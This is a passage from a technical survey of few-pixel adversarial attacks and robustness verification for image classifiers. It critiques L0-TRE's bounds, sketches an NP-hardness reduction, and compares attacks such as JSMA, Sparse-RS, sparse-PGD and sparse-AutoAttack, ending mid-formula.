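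In round 1, the tool combines A, B and C, which lowers the confidence to 0.45 and changes the label. Tightening cannot shorten this attack, so the upper bound is 2. In round 2, the pair D and E is first on the list, followed by F and G. The first pair leaves the confidence at 0.55 and the label unchanged. Adding the second pair lowers the confidence to 0.21. Restoring any of the four pixels raises it to at least 0.54, so even exhaustive tightening ends with a four-pixel attack, and the upper bound is now 3.

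Both attacks are genuine, so both upper bounds are correct, but the claim that later rounds always do at least as well is wrong. Ruan and colleagues also say the bounds improve "gradually, but strictly", though even an upper bound that never rose could stay the same for several rounds.

The paper's argument that the gap between the bounds closes has a separate problem, because it lets the lower bound grow to n, the total number of pixels. That happens only if no change to the image alters the label. A shorter argument works for all other images. If the smallest attack changes r + 1 pixels, and the search covers every subspace and finds the true lowest margin in each, then every round up to r raises the lower bound and round r + 1 finds the attack. The search ends with the right answer if it meets those two conditions, but the published tool meets neither.

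### Why the safe radius is hard to compute

Theorem 5 states that computing the safe radius is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class NP, including many scheduling, routing and logic puzzles for which none is known. As proof, Ruan and colleagues offer only their count of grid evaluations, (1 + 1/ε)ⁿ, which grows exponentially with n. This shows that their algorithm is slow, but it doesn't rule out a faster one. Sorting a list by trying every possible order also takes an exponential number of steps or more, yet fast sorting methods exist.

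Ruan and colleagues use the same count to argue that the L0 distance is harder to handle than the L1 and L2 norms, for which a grid search needs only (1/ε)ⁿ evaluations. Comparing these two slow algorithms doesn't establish how hard either problem is. In the IJCAI version, they repeat the claim that the appendix proves NP-hardness.

A proof of hardness requires a reduction, a quick way to turn any instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one. In their paper on the verifier Reluplex, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a reduction to prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of ReLU units can satisfy given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. NP-complete problems are NP-hard and also belong to NP. Their theorem covers a related problem, but it does not involve a limit on how many pixels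 may change.

A short reduction shows that the safe radius in pixels is NP-hard as well. It starts from vertex cover, a classic NP-hard problem. Given points with lines between some of them, the task is to select as few points as possible so that every line has at least one selected end. To turn this into a classifier, let each point be a grey pixel and start with a black image, where all pixels are 0. For each line between points u and v, add a unit that computes

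max(0, 1 − x_u − x_v).

The score of label A is the sum of these outputs, and the score of label B is always 0.5. In the black image every line contributes 1, so the label is A. It becomes B only if the sum drops below 0.5. If both ends of a line stayed black, that line would still contribute 1, so a successful attack must change at least one end of every line. Conversely, if an attack whitens any set of pixels that touches every line, the sum drops to 0. The smallest attack is therefore the same size as the smallest vertex cover, and the safe radius is one less than that size.

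In a small example, three points have a line between each pair. One white pixel reduces the contribution of two lines to 0, but the third line still contributes 1. Two white pixels reduce all three contributions to 0, so the safe radius is 1.

The conclusion of Theorem 5 is therefore right, even for networks with a single hidden layer. It means that no fast algorithm computes the safe radius for all networks, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. The safe radius may be much easier to compute for trained networks than for those built from vertex cover problems. For a fixed small t, the number of subspaces grows only polynomially with the size of the image, so the first rounds of the search are feasible.

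### Average robustness of two digit classifiers

The upper bounds in the experiments are sound despite these gaps. The lower bounds are strong evidence but not proofs, because both gaps can make the search miss an attack, and a missed attack makes a lower bound too high.

The most complete measurement is of a small classifier for digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. It has three convolutional layers, which pass small filters across the image, and labels 98.73% of the test digits correctly. Ruan and colleagues searched 5,300 test images, changing up to three pixels at a time. The estimate of test-set global robustness rose from 1.97 after round 1 to 2.1 at the end. Round 1 took less than 0.1 seconds per image on a notebook PC.

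The paper describes the first estimate as needing very little computation and falling within 7% of the true value, but that value is the tool's own final estimate, which used the same grid and the same test. Most but not all images had converged by the final estimate of 2.1, so it still includes some midpoints between unequal bounds.

Two averages can also agree closely even when the estimates for single images are far off. To show a bad case, Ruan and colleagues picked an image whose first attack changed 27 pixels. Its estimate after round 1 was 14, halfway between the bounds of 1 and 27. They report that round 2 reduced the uncertainty from 26 to 1. (These figures match the full gap between the bounds. They define uncertainty as half the gap, which would make the first figure 13.) A gap of 1 means that the smallest attack found changes one pixel more than the lower bound. The lower bound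 after round 2 is at most 2, so the new attack changes at most three pixels, and the estimate of 14 was far too high.

Yet the average over all images rose. This average is the midpoint between the average lower and upper bounds, so the lower bounds must have risen by more in total than the upper bounds fell. Large overestimates for some images had nearly cancelled out small underestimates for many others, but such errors may not cancel out for another network.

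The second classifier reads full 28 by 28 pixel digits and labels 99.16% of them correctly. Ruan and colleagues ran up to two rounds on 2,400 randomly chosen test images. They report tight estimates for most images, even though the network has tens of thousands of hidden units. They give the averages only in a chart. They describe the small classifier as less robust, but the two classifiers differ in both resolution and architecture, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of each.

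### Attacks and test cases

The upper-bound step can also be used as an attack, and Ruan and colleagues compared it with five other methods on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Two of these, JSMA and C&W, use the network's gradients to choose changes. The other three, DLV, SafeCV and DeepGame, search for changes. Ruan and colleagues ran only the first round of L0-TRE.

On CIFAR-10 it found the smallest attacks of all the methods compared, with 2.62 changed pixels on average. In the convention used here, this corresponds to a mean upper bound of 1.62. If the 2.62 counts single colour values, the number of pixels could be smaller. On MNIST, its attacks were smaller than those of JSMA, DLV and SafeCV and similar in size to those of C&W and DeepGame. The 2018 version's conclusion that the method "dominates all existing approaches" is therefore too strong for MNIST.

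On MNIST, L0-TRE was 18 times faster than JSMA, 100 times faster than C&W, 357 times faster than SafeCV and 1,050 times faster than DLV. Much of this speedup comes from the hardware. In a separate test, running L0-TRE on a GPU instead of a CPU made it 38 times faster on MNIST and 93 times faster on CIFAR-10. The GPU's 38-fold gain on MNIST is about twice L0-TRE's lead over JSMA.

The tasks also differed. Ruan and colleagues ran JSMA as a targeted attack, which tries to produce a particular wrong label, and repeated it for every wrong label. L0-TRE succeeds with any wrong label, which is usually easier. Ruan and colleagues also limited C&W to 100 iterations, and a longer run might have found attacks that change fewer pixels. Under these settings, a simple search was competitive with the attacks available in 2018, but the results do not compare it with later methods.

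Ruan and colleagues also adapted the search to generate test cases that increase neuron coverage, the share of hidden units that at least one test input activates. For each inactive unit, the search looks for an input that activates it and differs from an existing test image in as few pixels as possible. (The printed constraint reverses this and requires a new input that leaves an active unit inactive.) Coverage reached 98.95% on MNIST and 98.63% on CIFAR-10. Of two other test generators, DeepConcolic reached 97.60% and 84.98%, and the three modes of DeepXplore reached between 77.56% and 83.25% across both datasets. High coverage means that the tests exercise most of the network, but it does not bound the safe radius.

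### Seven digit architectures

To test whether the method could guide network design, Ruan and colleagues trained seven digit classifiers on the same hardware with the same training settings. They evaluated each on 1,000 test images, changing up to two pixels at a time.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Batch normalisation layers | Dropout layers | Units in the extra fully connected layer | Test accuracy |
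|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN-1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none | 97.75% |
| DNN-2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | none | 97.95% |
| DNN-3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | none | 98.38% |
| DNN-4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 128 | 99.06% |
| DNN-5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 128 | 99.16% |
| DNN-6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 128 | 99.13% |
| DNN-7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 256 | 99.41% |

Batch normalisation rescales the values that pass between layers, and dropout switches off random units during training. Ruan and colleagues found DNN-1 and DNN-3 more robust than the more accurate DNN-6 and DNN-7, so higher accuracy need not come with a higher estimate of robustness.

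The evidence on individual layers is weaker. DNN-3 was more robust than DNN-2, and the two differ only in one batch normalisation layer, so this is a clean comparison of two trained networks. DNN-6 was less robust than DNN-5, which Ruan and colleagues attribute to its additional convolutional layer, but the batch normalisation also moves from the second convolutional layer to the third. DNN-7 has the most convolutional layers and was among the less robust networks. It also has the most batch normalisation, which may improve robustness on their reading of DNN-3.

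The comparison used one trained copy of each architecture. Training starts from random values, so two copies of the same architecture can also differ in robustness. Telling how much of a difference comes from the design would require several copies of each. For images that had not converged after two rounds, the estimates are only midpoints.

### Five ImageNet networks and one photograph

The largest networks in the study are five ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, which has 8 layers, and VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, whose names give their layer counts. The settings list 20 randomly chosen photographs, but Ruan and colleagues discuss numerical results for only one. They ran a single round and report a local robustness of 2 for AlexNet, the lowest of the five, and 15 for VGG-16, the highest.

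For AlexNet, they regard the attack of size 2 as the smallest possible, since round 1 found no one-pixel attack. The safe radius would then be 1. But if the search varied single colour values, as their definitions specify, the two changed values could belong to the same pixel, in which case a one-pixel attack would exist.

The figure of 15 for VGG-16 is less certain. After one round the lower bound cannot exceed 1, so the figure depends almost entirely on the attack that the search found. If 15 is the attack size, the safe radius may be anything from 1 to 14. If 15 is the midpoint of the bounds, the attack changed 29 pixels and the safe radius may be as high as 28. An attack that changes fewer pixels could lower VGG-16's figure to AlexNet's.

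For this photograph, VGG-19 had a lower estimate than VGG-16, and ResNet-101 had a lower estimate than ResNet-50. Ruan and colleagues conclude that among networks of similar structure, the deeper one is less robust. If depth made no difference and each comparison were a coin flip, the deeper network would have the lower estimate in both comparisons one time in four. AlexNet, the shallowest of the five networks, had the lowest estimate, but its structure is different.

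Results for all 20 photographs would be more informative. A two-sided sign test would be significant at the 5% level only if one network of a pair came out ahead on at least 15 of them. Even then, the result would apply only to those two trained networks. Attributing the difference to depth would require training several networks at each depth and keeping the rest of the design the same.

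## Attacks that show how few pixels suffice

Better attacks tighten the upper bounds that an exhaustive search leaves loose. A successful attack on m pixels caps the safe radius at m − 1, no matter how the attacker found those pixels, and checking the attack takes one run of the network. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* re-checks every success this way, confirming that the network misclassifies the image, at most k pixels differ from the original, and all values lie between 0 and 1.

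A failed attack does not prove that no successful attack exists. A 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, as Deng and colleagues note, and an attack that runs for 10,000 steps tries at most 10,000 of them. For example, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, attacked ABS, a digit classifier with a reputation for robustness, by changing up to 12 pixels. An earlier attack had left ABS with an apparent robust accuracy of 69%, and theirs reduced it to 45% on 100 test images.

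### Smallest attacks and fixed budgets

Some attacks search for the smallest number of pixels that must change to alter the label. The number found for each image is an upper bound on that image's safe radius, so the average over all images is an upper bound on the mean safe radius. When an attack fails on an image, the bound for that image is the total number of pixels, which is 1,024 on CIFAR-10. Many papers report the median attack size instead. A few failures hardly affect the median, but the median does not bound the mean.

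Other attacks can change up to a fixed number of pixels, k, and stop as soon as the label changes, without minimizing the number of pixels changed. The share of images they leave correctly classified is an upper bound on robust accuracy at k.

Since the mean safe radius is the sum of the robust accuracies, running a fixed-budget attack at several budgets also gives an upper bound on it. For the L2-trained CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier, a ResNet-18 by Sehwag and colleagues, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that sparse-AutoAttack leaves 59.7% of 1,000 images unbroken at k = 5, 31.3% at k = 10, 13.2% at k = 15 and none at k = 30. Robust accuracy never rises with k, so budgets 1 to 4 add at most 4 pixels to the mean, budgets 5 to 9 at most 5 × 0.597 ≈ 3.0, budgets 10 to 14 at most 1.6, and budgets 15 to 29 at most 2.0. The mean safe radius over these images is therefore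 at most about 10.5 pixels.

The same calculation gives a looser bound of 16 pixels for a network that Gowal and colleagues trained against L-infinity changes, although the attacks break more of its images at k = 5, 10 and 15. Seven of the 1,000 images survive at k = 30 and account for 7.0 of the 16 pixels.

### From evolutionary search to projection

The one-pixel attack of Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2019) is an early evolutionary search. It keeps a population of candidates, each specifying a pixel's position and its new colour. It creates a new candidate by adding a scaled difference between two candidates to a third. The new candidate replaces an old one if it lowers the network's confidence in the correct label further. The search uses the network's scores but doesn't need its gradients. Each successful attack proves that the image has a safe radius of 0.

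*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced CornerSearch, which combines one-pixel changes into a larger attack. It first sets each pixel in turn to the eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each 0 or 1. This first pass alone takes 8,192 evaluations for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for an ImageNet photograph. For each wrong label, CornerSearch then ranks the changes by how far they shift the scores towards that label. It combines k changes drawn at random from the top N, choosing the change ranked i with probability (2N − 2i + 1)/N² in each draw, and raises k until the label changes. It tries many combinations of each size, whereas L0-TRE adds changes strictly in order of rank.

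Croce and Hein also adapted projected gradient descent, a standard attack in other norms. That attack moves all pixel values a small step in the direction that increases the network's loss, a number that grows as the correct label's score falls behind. It then projects the result, which means moving to the nearest image that the attacker is allowed to produce. Their version, PGD0, needs the nearest image with at most k changed pixels. Let x be a pixel's original colour, y its colour after the gradient step, and z the colour y with each value clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The pixel's gain is

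‖y − x‖² − ‖y − z‖².

PGD0 sets the k pixels with the largest gains to their colours z and restores all others to their original values. Suppose the step moves two grey pixels by 0.8 each, one from 0.5 to 1.3 and the other from 0.9 to 1.7. The first has a gain of 0.64 − 0.09 = 0.55, while the second has a gain of only 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15 because it was already close to white. With a budget of one pixel, PGD0 changes the one that started at 0.5.

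This projection discards most of each gradient step, and Zhong and Liu find that PGD0 is very likely to get stuck in a local maximum of the loss. On nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, PGD0 fails on 15% to 30% of the images at k = 20, while sparse-AutoAttack fails on 5% to 14%.

### A smooth substitute for the count

The number of changed values jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as one value moves, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with the smooth sum

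δ₁² / (δ₁² + σ) + δ₂² / (δ₂² + σ) + …,

where δᵢ is the change to value i and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to this sum, a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, and an unchanged value contributes 0.

The attack, also called σ-zero, adds this sum, divided by the number of values in the image, to the margin and runs gradient descent on the total. While the network misclassifies the image, the margin term is zero and the descent only reduces the sum. If this restores the correct label, the margin term returns. After each step, the attack also undoes every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3, rises slightly while the image is misclassified and falls otherwise. The attack outputs the misclassified image with the fewest changed values.

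Because σ-zero counts colour values on colour images, an attack on 24 values may touch anywhere from 8 to 24 pixels. Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero beat three fixed-budget attacks, including Sparse-RS and sparse-PGD, in 17 of 18 configurations. They gave it 1,000 steps and set the budgets for colour images in colour values. (Their results also have Sparse-RS slightly ahead on one digit network at a budget of 24, with 98.92% of attacks successful against 98.11%.)

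The ranking of attacks on CIFAR-10 changes when the budget is in pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran σ-zero for 10,000 steps and counted a success only if the returned image differed in at most k pixels. At k = 20, σ-zero failed to break 19% to 37% of the images on the nine RobustBench networks. Apart from the change of unit, σ-zero may do worse here because it does not aim at a particular budget. It did much better on ImageNet at k = 50. On a ResNet-50 that Wong and colleagues trained against L-infinity changes, σ-zero failed to break 6.9% of the images, compared with 7.6% for sparse-AutoAttack.

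### Sparse-RS: random swaps

Sparse-RS is a random search with a fixed budget. It keeps a set M of exactly k pixels and gives each an extreme colour. Both the pixels and the colours are random at the start. Step i then consists of the following:

1. Choose a random set A of αᵢk pixels in M and a random set B of equally many pixels outside M.
2. Form the new set M′ = (M \ A) ∪ B, and give each pixel in B a random extreme colour.
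3. Run the network on the new image. If the loss is lower than before, replace M with M′. Otherwise keep M.

The loss is usually the margin, which the attacker tries to reduce, and the search ends when it becomes negative. The fraction αᵢ shrinks on a fixed schedule. With k = 20 and a starting fraction of 0.8, the first steps swap 16 pixels at once and the last steps only one or two.

The rule in step 3 makes the search far faster than choosing pixels without regard to the loss. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* analyzes a simplified case in which 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful and each lowers the margin by the same amount. An attack changes 20 pixels and succeeds if ten of them are helpful. Swapping one pixel at a time and keeping only improvements takes about 300 steps on average, whereas choosing sets without regard to the loss succeeds at most about once in 70 million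 steps.

In 2020, Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS on 500 ImageNet photographs with a limit of k = 50 pixels, about 0.1% of each image. The error rate rose to 98.2% for VGG-16 and 95.8% for ResNet-50. PGD0 reached 87.0% and 81.2%, even though it could use the networks' gradients and Sparse-RS could not.

### Sparse-PGD: a continuous mask

Zhong and Liu's sparse-PGD uses gradients to choose both the pixels and their colours. It splits the attack into a colour change p for every pixel and a mask m, which is 1 for the k pixels that change and 0 for the rest. The attacked image is x + p · m, multiplied pixel by pixel. A gradient cannot adjust a mask of zeros and ones, so the attack also stores a continuous score s for each pixel. If L is the loss, which this attack tries to increase, and g is the gradient of L with respect to the scores, one step is

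p ← clip(p + α · sign(∂L/∂p))

s ← s + β · g / ‖g‖

m ← 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores, 0 for the others.

Here α and β are step sizes, and clipping keeps all values of x + p between 0 and 1. Selecting the highest scores has no useful derivative, so g instead uses the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose k is 2 and three pixels have scores of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The mask selects the pixels with scores 1.2 and 0.4. If a step raises the lowest score from 0.3 to 0.5 without changing the others, that pixel replaces the one with score 0.4 in the mask. Many steps don't change the order of the scores, so the mask stays the same. After three such steps in a row without success, the attack draws new random scores.

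The colour update has two versions. The projected gradient changes the colours of only the k pixels in the mask, while the unprojected gradient changes every pixel's colour and weights each change by the sigmoid of the pixel's score. This way, a pixel already has a suitable colour when it enters the mask. Neither version is stronger on every network. Both move to the new image after each step, even if the loss has got worse for the attacker.

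### Why the standard test is an ensemble

Sparse-AutoAttack runs the unprojected version of sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 steps. Only images that the network still classifies correctly go on to the next attack. An image that withstands all three takes as much computation as 70,000 forward passes, counting each gradient computation as two passes.

No single member is reliable against every network. Zhong and Liu trained two networks, listed as sAT and sTRADES in the table below, against sparse-PGD. At k = 20, the two versions of sparse-PGD leave 75% to 84% of the images unbroken on these networks, while Sparse-RS leaves 35% to 61%. The gradients of these networks are a poor guide, because the pixels they favor tend to help the attack less than others do. Sparse-PGD follows the gradients, while Sparse-RS ignores them and checks the loss. Sparse-RS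 is the weaker attack on an ImageNet XCiT-S12, a transformer network, at k = 50, because random choices among 50,176 pixels rarely include useful ones. It leaves 40.3% of the images unbroken, compared with 30.5% for the projected version of sparse-PGD.

The ensemble sparse-AutoAttack, which Zhong and colleagues in 2025 called the most powerful sparse attack, still misses many successful attacks. Gradient-guided Random Search, a 2026 method that the next section explains, breaks significantly more images than the whole ensemble in 8 of 18 settings. The last column of the table counts an image as broken if either the ensemble or this search breaks it. All results are from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*.

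| Network | Trained against | k | Images | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | With newer search added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | nothing | 5 | 2,000 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Gowal PreAct ResNet-18 | L-infinity | 20 | 2,000 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Sehwag ResNet-18 | L2 | 20 | 2,000 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
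| CIFAR-10, Rebuffi WideResNet-28-10 | L2 | 20 | 1,000 | 15.4% | 18.2% | 13.7% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT PreAct ResNet-18 | few pixels | 20 | 2,000 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES PreAct ResNet-18 | few pixels | 20 | 2,000 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 56.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | nothing | 50 | 1,000 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet, Salman ResNet-50 | L-infinity | 50 | 1,000 | 10.5% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
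| ImageNet, Debenedetti XCiT-S12 | L-infinity | 50 | 1,000 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 23.4% |

Adding the newer search lowers the bound for the XCiT by five points, which suggests that another attack might break some of the remaining 23.4% of images.

### What training against sparse attacks achieves

Adversarial training attacks each batch of training images and then adjusts the network to classify the attacked images correctly. Zhong and Liu ran sparse-PGD for 20 steps per batch, with a larger pixel budget than in the later tests. They found that 20 steps of Sparse-RS were too weak for adversarial training. Their sAT network uses plain adversarial training, and their sTRADES network uses TRADES, a variant that also penalises differences between the outputs for the original and the attacked image.

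Under sparse-AutoAttack at k = 20, an sAT network still classified 36.2% of the whole CIFAR-10 test set correctly, and an sTRADES network 61.7%. The best network trained against another norm reached 16.9%, and networks trained with PGD0 reached at most 4.5%. The sTRADES network was modestly less accurate on unmodified images, at 89.8% compared with 93.9% for a network without adversarial training. On 500 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-label subset of ImageNet, an sAT network classified 61.2% correctly under attack at k = 200, and an ordinary network classified none correctly.

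Other results in the same paper show that these scores are much too high. Zhong and Liu also attacked the networks by changing square patches of pixels. Two patches of 3 by 3 pixels cover at most 18 pixels, so this attack stays within a budget of 20 pixels. Under it, the sTRADES network classified only 46.7% of the images correctly, so its robust accuracy at k = 20 is at most that, 15 points below the score from sparse-AutoAttack's search over scattered pixels.

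The difference is larger on ImageNet-100. The sAT network that had scored 61.2% classified 10.0% of the images correctly when attacked with two patches of 10 by 10 pixels, which cover at most 200 pixels. Training against sparse-PGD thus improved robust accuracy at k = 200 by at most ten points on this sample. Zhong and Liu correctly treat the patches as a type of attack not used in training, although a pixel budget allows the pixels to lie anywhere. Sparse-AutoAttack's search over scattered pixels could in principle have found the same patches, but it missed them on about half of the images. Adding patch attacks to the ensemble would tighten its upper bounds on robust accuracy without changing the budget.

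## Saliency maps as guides to which pixels to change

There are so many sets of pixels that attacks and exhaustive searches both need a way to choose where to start. A saliency map gives each pixel a score that estimates how much changing it affects the output. If a search uses these scores only to decide which sets to examine first, it still covers every set, so a bad map slows the search but cannot make a lower bound wrong. A search that skips low-scoring pixels may miss a successful attack, so it gives only an upper bound, based on the attacks it does find.

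A 28 by 28 image has 306,936 pairs of pixels. Keeping only the 100 pixels with the highest saliency scores leaves 4,950 pairs to search. If none of these pairs can change the label, this rules out two-pixel attacks only within those 100 pixels, and an attack may still use any of the other 684. Ordering the pairs instead of discarding some saves work only if a two-pixel attack exists, because a good order lets the search find it early and stop. Otherwise the search has to go through all 306,936 pairs.

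### Output derivatives: JSMA

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, JSMA, takes its scores from the network's derivatives. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed it to push an image towards a chosen wrong label t. Let F_j be the network's score for label j and x_i the value of pixel i in a grey image. The saliency of pixel i is

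S(i) = (∂F_t/∂x_i) · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i|

if brightening the pixel raises the target's score and lowers the sum of all other scores. Otherwise S(i) is 0. A mirrored formula scores pixels for darkening.

Few pixels meet both conditions, so the attack adds the derivatives of two pixels and scores them as a pair. In an example from the paper, brightening one pixel changes the target's score at a rate of 5 and the sum of the other labels' scores at a rate of 0.1. For a second pixel, the rates are −0.5 and −6. Each pixel scores 0 by itself, because the first slightly raises the other labels' scores and the second slightly lowers the target's. Their rates sum to 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair scores 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

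Papernot and colleagues use the scores that the network computes before it rescales them into confidences. Because confidences add up to 1, using them would make the derivatives of the other labels sum to minus the target's derivative, and the formula would reduce to the square of the target's derivative.

At each step, JSMA turns the best pair of pixels white, removes both from the list of candidates and recomputes the derivatives. It never restores a pixel. JSMA ranks all 306,936 pairs using only arithmetic on derivatives it has already computed, whereas the second round of L0-TRE runs the network on 4.9 million images to rank the same pairs.

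The test used 30,000 handwritten digits and LeNet, an early convolutional network. Each digit was attacked once for each of its nine wrong labels, making 270,000 attacks. Each attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, or 112 pixels at two per step. The attacks produced the target label in 97.10% of cases, and successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. An attacker who accepts any wrong label needs fewer than 32 changes on average, because only the smallest of the nine attacks on each digit then counts.

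Papernot and colleagues also propose a robustness measure computed from the map alone. Their "adversarial distance" is the share of pixels with a score of zero, and a network's robustness is the smallest such distance over many images and target labels. In their tests, the distance roughly tracked how hard it was to turn one digit into another, but it does not bound the safe radius. If only one of 784 pixels has a positive score, the adversarial distance is 0.999, close to the maximum, yet changing that pixel may alter the label.

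### Image features and tree search: SafeCV and DeepGame

A saliency map can also come from the image alone. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) presents SafeCV, a tool built on SIFT. SIFT is a standard algorithm that finds distinctive spots without a neural network and returns the position, size and strength of each. SafeCV centres a bell curve on each spot, sets its width by the spot's size and its weight by the spot's strength, and combines the curves to give each pixel a probability of selection. (The printed formula multiplies the curves, although a mixture of this kind adds them.) A bell curve never reaches zero, so every pixel has some chance of selection. The map is the same for every classifier, so it cannot reflect which pixels a particular network relies on.

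SafeCV treats the attack as a game between two players. One picks a spot, and the other picks a pixel near it and sets its values to the maximum or minimum. In the experiments, the players cooperate to change the label in as few moves as possible. Monte Carlo tree search explores their moves by building a tree of partial attacks. It repeatedly follows branches that have given good results or that it has rarely visited, adds new moves at the end, and then plays random moves until the game ends. A successful attack earns a reward of 1 divided by the number of changes, and this reward is credited to every branch on the path to it.

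With one minute per image and 1,000 images from each dataset, SafeCV's attacks changed an average of 14.1 values on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10. Wicker and colleagues quote published averages of 8.5 and 5.8 for C&W, an attack that uses gradients, and of 17 to 25 for two versions of JSMA. They conclude that SafeCV beats JSMA but not C&W. The CIFAR-10 figures do not establish that C&W did better, because C&W's 5.8 counts pixels and SafeCV's 9 counts colour values, according to a footnote in the paper. Each pixel has three colour values, so SafeCV may have changed as few as three pixels on average, fewer than C&W.

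SafeCV was also tested on a network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights. It changed the network's label to "green" on all of about 500 dashboard photographs that had been labelled otherwise, taking 0.21 seconds per image. It altered 3.23 colour values on average, which is little more than one pixel if each move changed all three of a pixel's colour values.

The same search can in principle prove that no attack exists, but only with a grid of values fine enough for the network's Lipschitz constant and a complete exploration of the game tree. Wicker and colleagues estimate that the tree has roughly 1,000²⁰ states for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so a one-minute run can find attacks but can't complete the proof. Their condition on the grid also can't be met if pixels can take any value between 0 and 1. It requires a spacing of at most 2ℓ/K, where K is the Lipschitz constant and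 ℓ is the smallest difference in the original label's confidence between any two images with different labels. Two images on either side of a decision boundary can have almost the same confidences, so ℓ is zero and no grid is fine enough. A test based on the lowest margin found on the grid, like the one derived earlier for L0-TRE, doesn't need ℓ.

DeepGame, the successor to SafeCV, also computes lower bounds. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) describe it in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. It keeps tree search for the upper bounds and adds Admissible A* for the lower ones. Admissible A* always extends the partial attack that could be shortest, using estimates that never exceed the true remaining distance. Once the search has ruled out every shorter attack on the grid, the Lipschitz constant limits how much closer an attack between grid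 points could be.

DeepGame can take its features from SIFT or from a saliency map. Either way, every pixel belongs to exactly one feature, so the map guides the search without excluding any pixels. Wu and colleagues state that DeepGame's guarantees, which cover distances such as L1, L2 and L-infinity, do not extend to L0. They count changed pixels only when comparing attacks, so those counts give upper bounds on the safe radius.

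### Measured effects and a fixed order: L0-TRE and GreedyPixel

The sensitivities that L0-TRE measures for single pixels in its first round form a saliency map. Ruan and colleagues also offer these maps to help people interpret a network, and include them in their case study on five ImageNet networks. Unlike a derivative, each sensitivity reflects a full change of the pixel, but measuring it takes much more computation. With three values tested per pixel, a map of a 224 by 224 photograph takes about 150,000 network evaluations, or three times as many if the search treats each colour value separately, whereas one backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel.

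A map that scores pixels one at a time misses interactions between them, like the one in the earlier four-pixel example, where the smallest attack left out the most sensitive pixel. Maps from later rounds would capture these interactions. But those rounds score sets of pixels, so drawing a map requires a rule for converting set scores into pixel scores, such as giving each pixel the score of the best set that contains it.

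GreedyPixel, an attack published in 2025, ranks the pixels once, by the gradient at the unmodified image, then sets their colours one at a time in that order. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested GreedyPixel on only the top k pixels of the ranking, which makes the test a good measure of how much skipping low-scoring pixels weakens the attack. At k = 20, GreedyPixel failed to break 48% to 69% of the images on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, while the ensemble sparse-AutoAttack failed on only 5% to 14%. For many images, then, a successful set of 20 pixels exists but differs from the 20 with the highest initial scores.

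### How far to trust the gradient

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but an attacker with a pixel budget can make each change as large as possible. For example, Papernot and colleagues trained a toy network with two inputs to output 1 only when both are 1. Its derivatives are small near the inputs (1, 0), so they conclude that adversarial examples are harder to find there than near (1, 0.4). This is reasonable if smaller changes count as better attacks. But an attacker who may change one input by any amount can raise the second input from 0 to 1, which moves the output from about 0 to about 1 even though the derivative at the starting point is small.

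*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error of such predictions. Suppose an attack changes the colour of one pixel by a vector v. Multiplying v by the gradient of the margin gives the predicted change in the margin. This is exact if the gradient stays constant, but the gradient may drift as the colour changes. If it drifts by at most λ times the distance moved, adding up the drift along the way gives an error of at most λ‖v‖²/2. Each of the C colour values moves by at most 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C and

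|true change − predicted change| ≤ λC/2.

For example, suppose an attack turns a black pixel white in a grey-scale image, and the gradient predicts that the margin will fall by 0.3. If λ is 0.4, the error is at most 0.2, so the margin falls by between 0.1 and 0.5. If λ is 1, the margin could fall by as much as 0.8 or rise by as much as 0.2. If the attack changes the pixel by only 0.01, the predicted fall is 0.003 and the error is at most 0.00005, even with λ = 1. Gradients are therefore a much better guide for attacks that make many small changes than for attacks that make a few large ones.

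The same bound implies that the gradient is certain to rank two pixels correctly only if their predicted effects differ by more than the sum of their possible errors. The study does not estimate λ for any network, and ReLU networks are only piecewise smooth. The bound explains why gradient scores can fail, but it cannot be used to predict when they will.

To find out how often they do fail, the study measured two scores during a search. The add score is the largest fall in the margin that the gradient predicts from changing a new pixel. For pixel i, with colour values x_ic and gradient g_ic in channel c, it is

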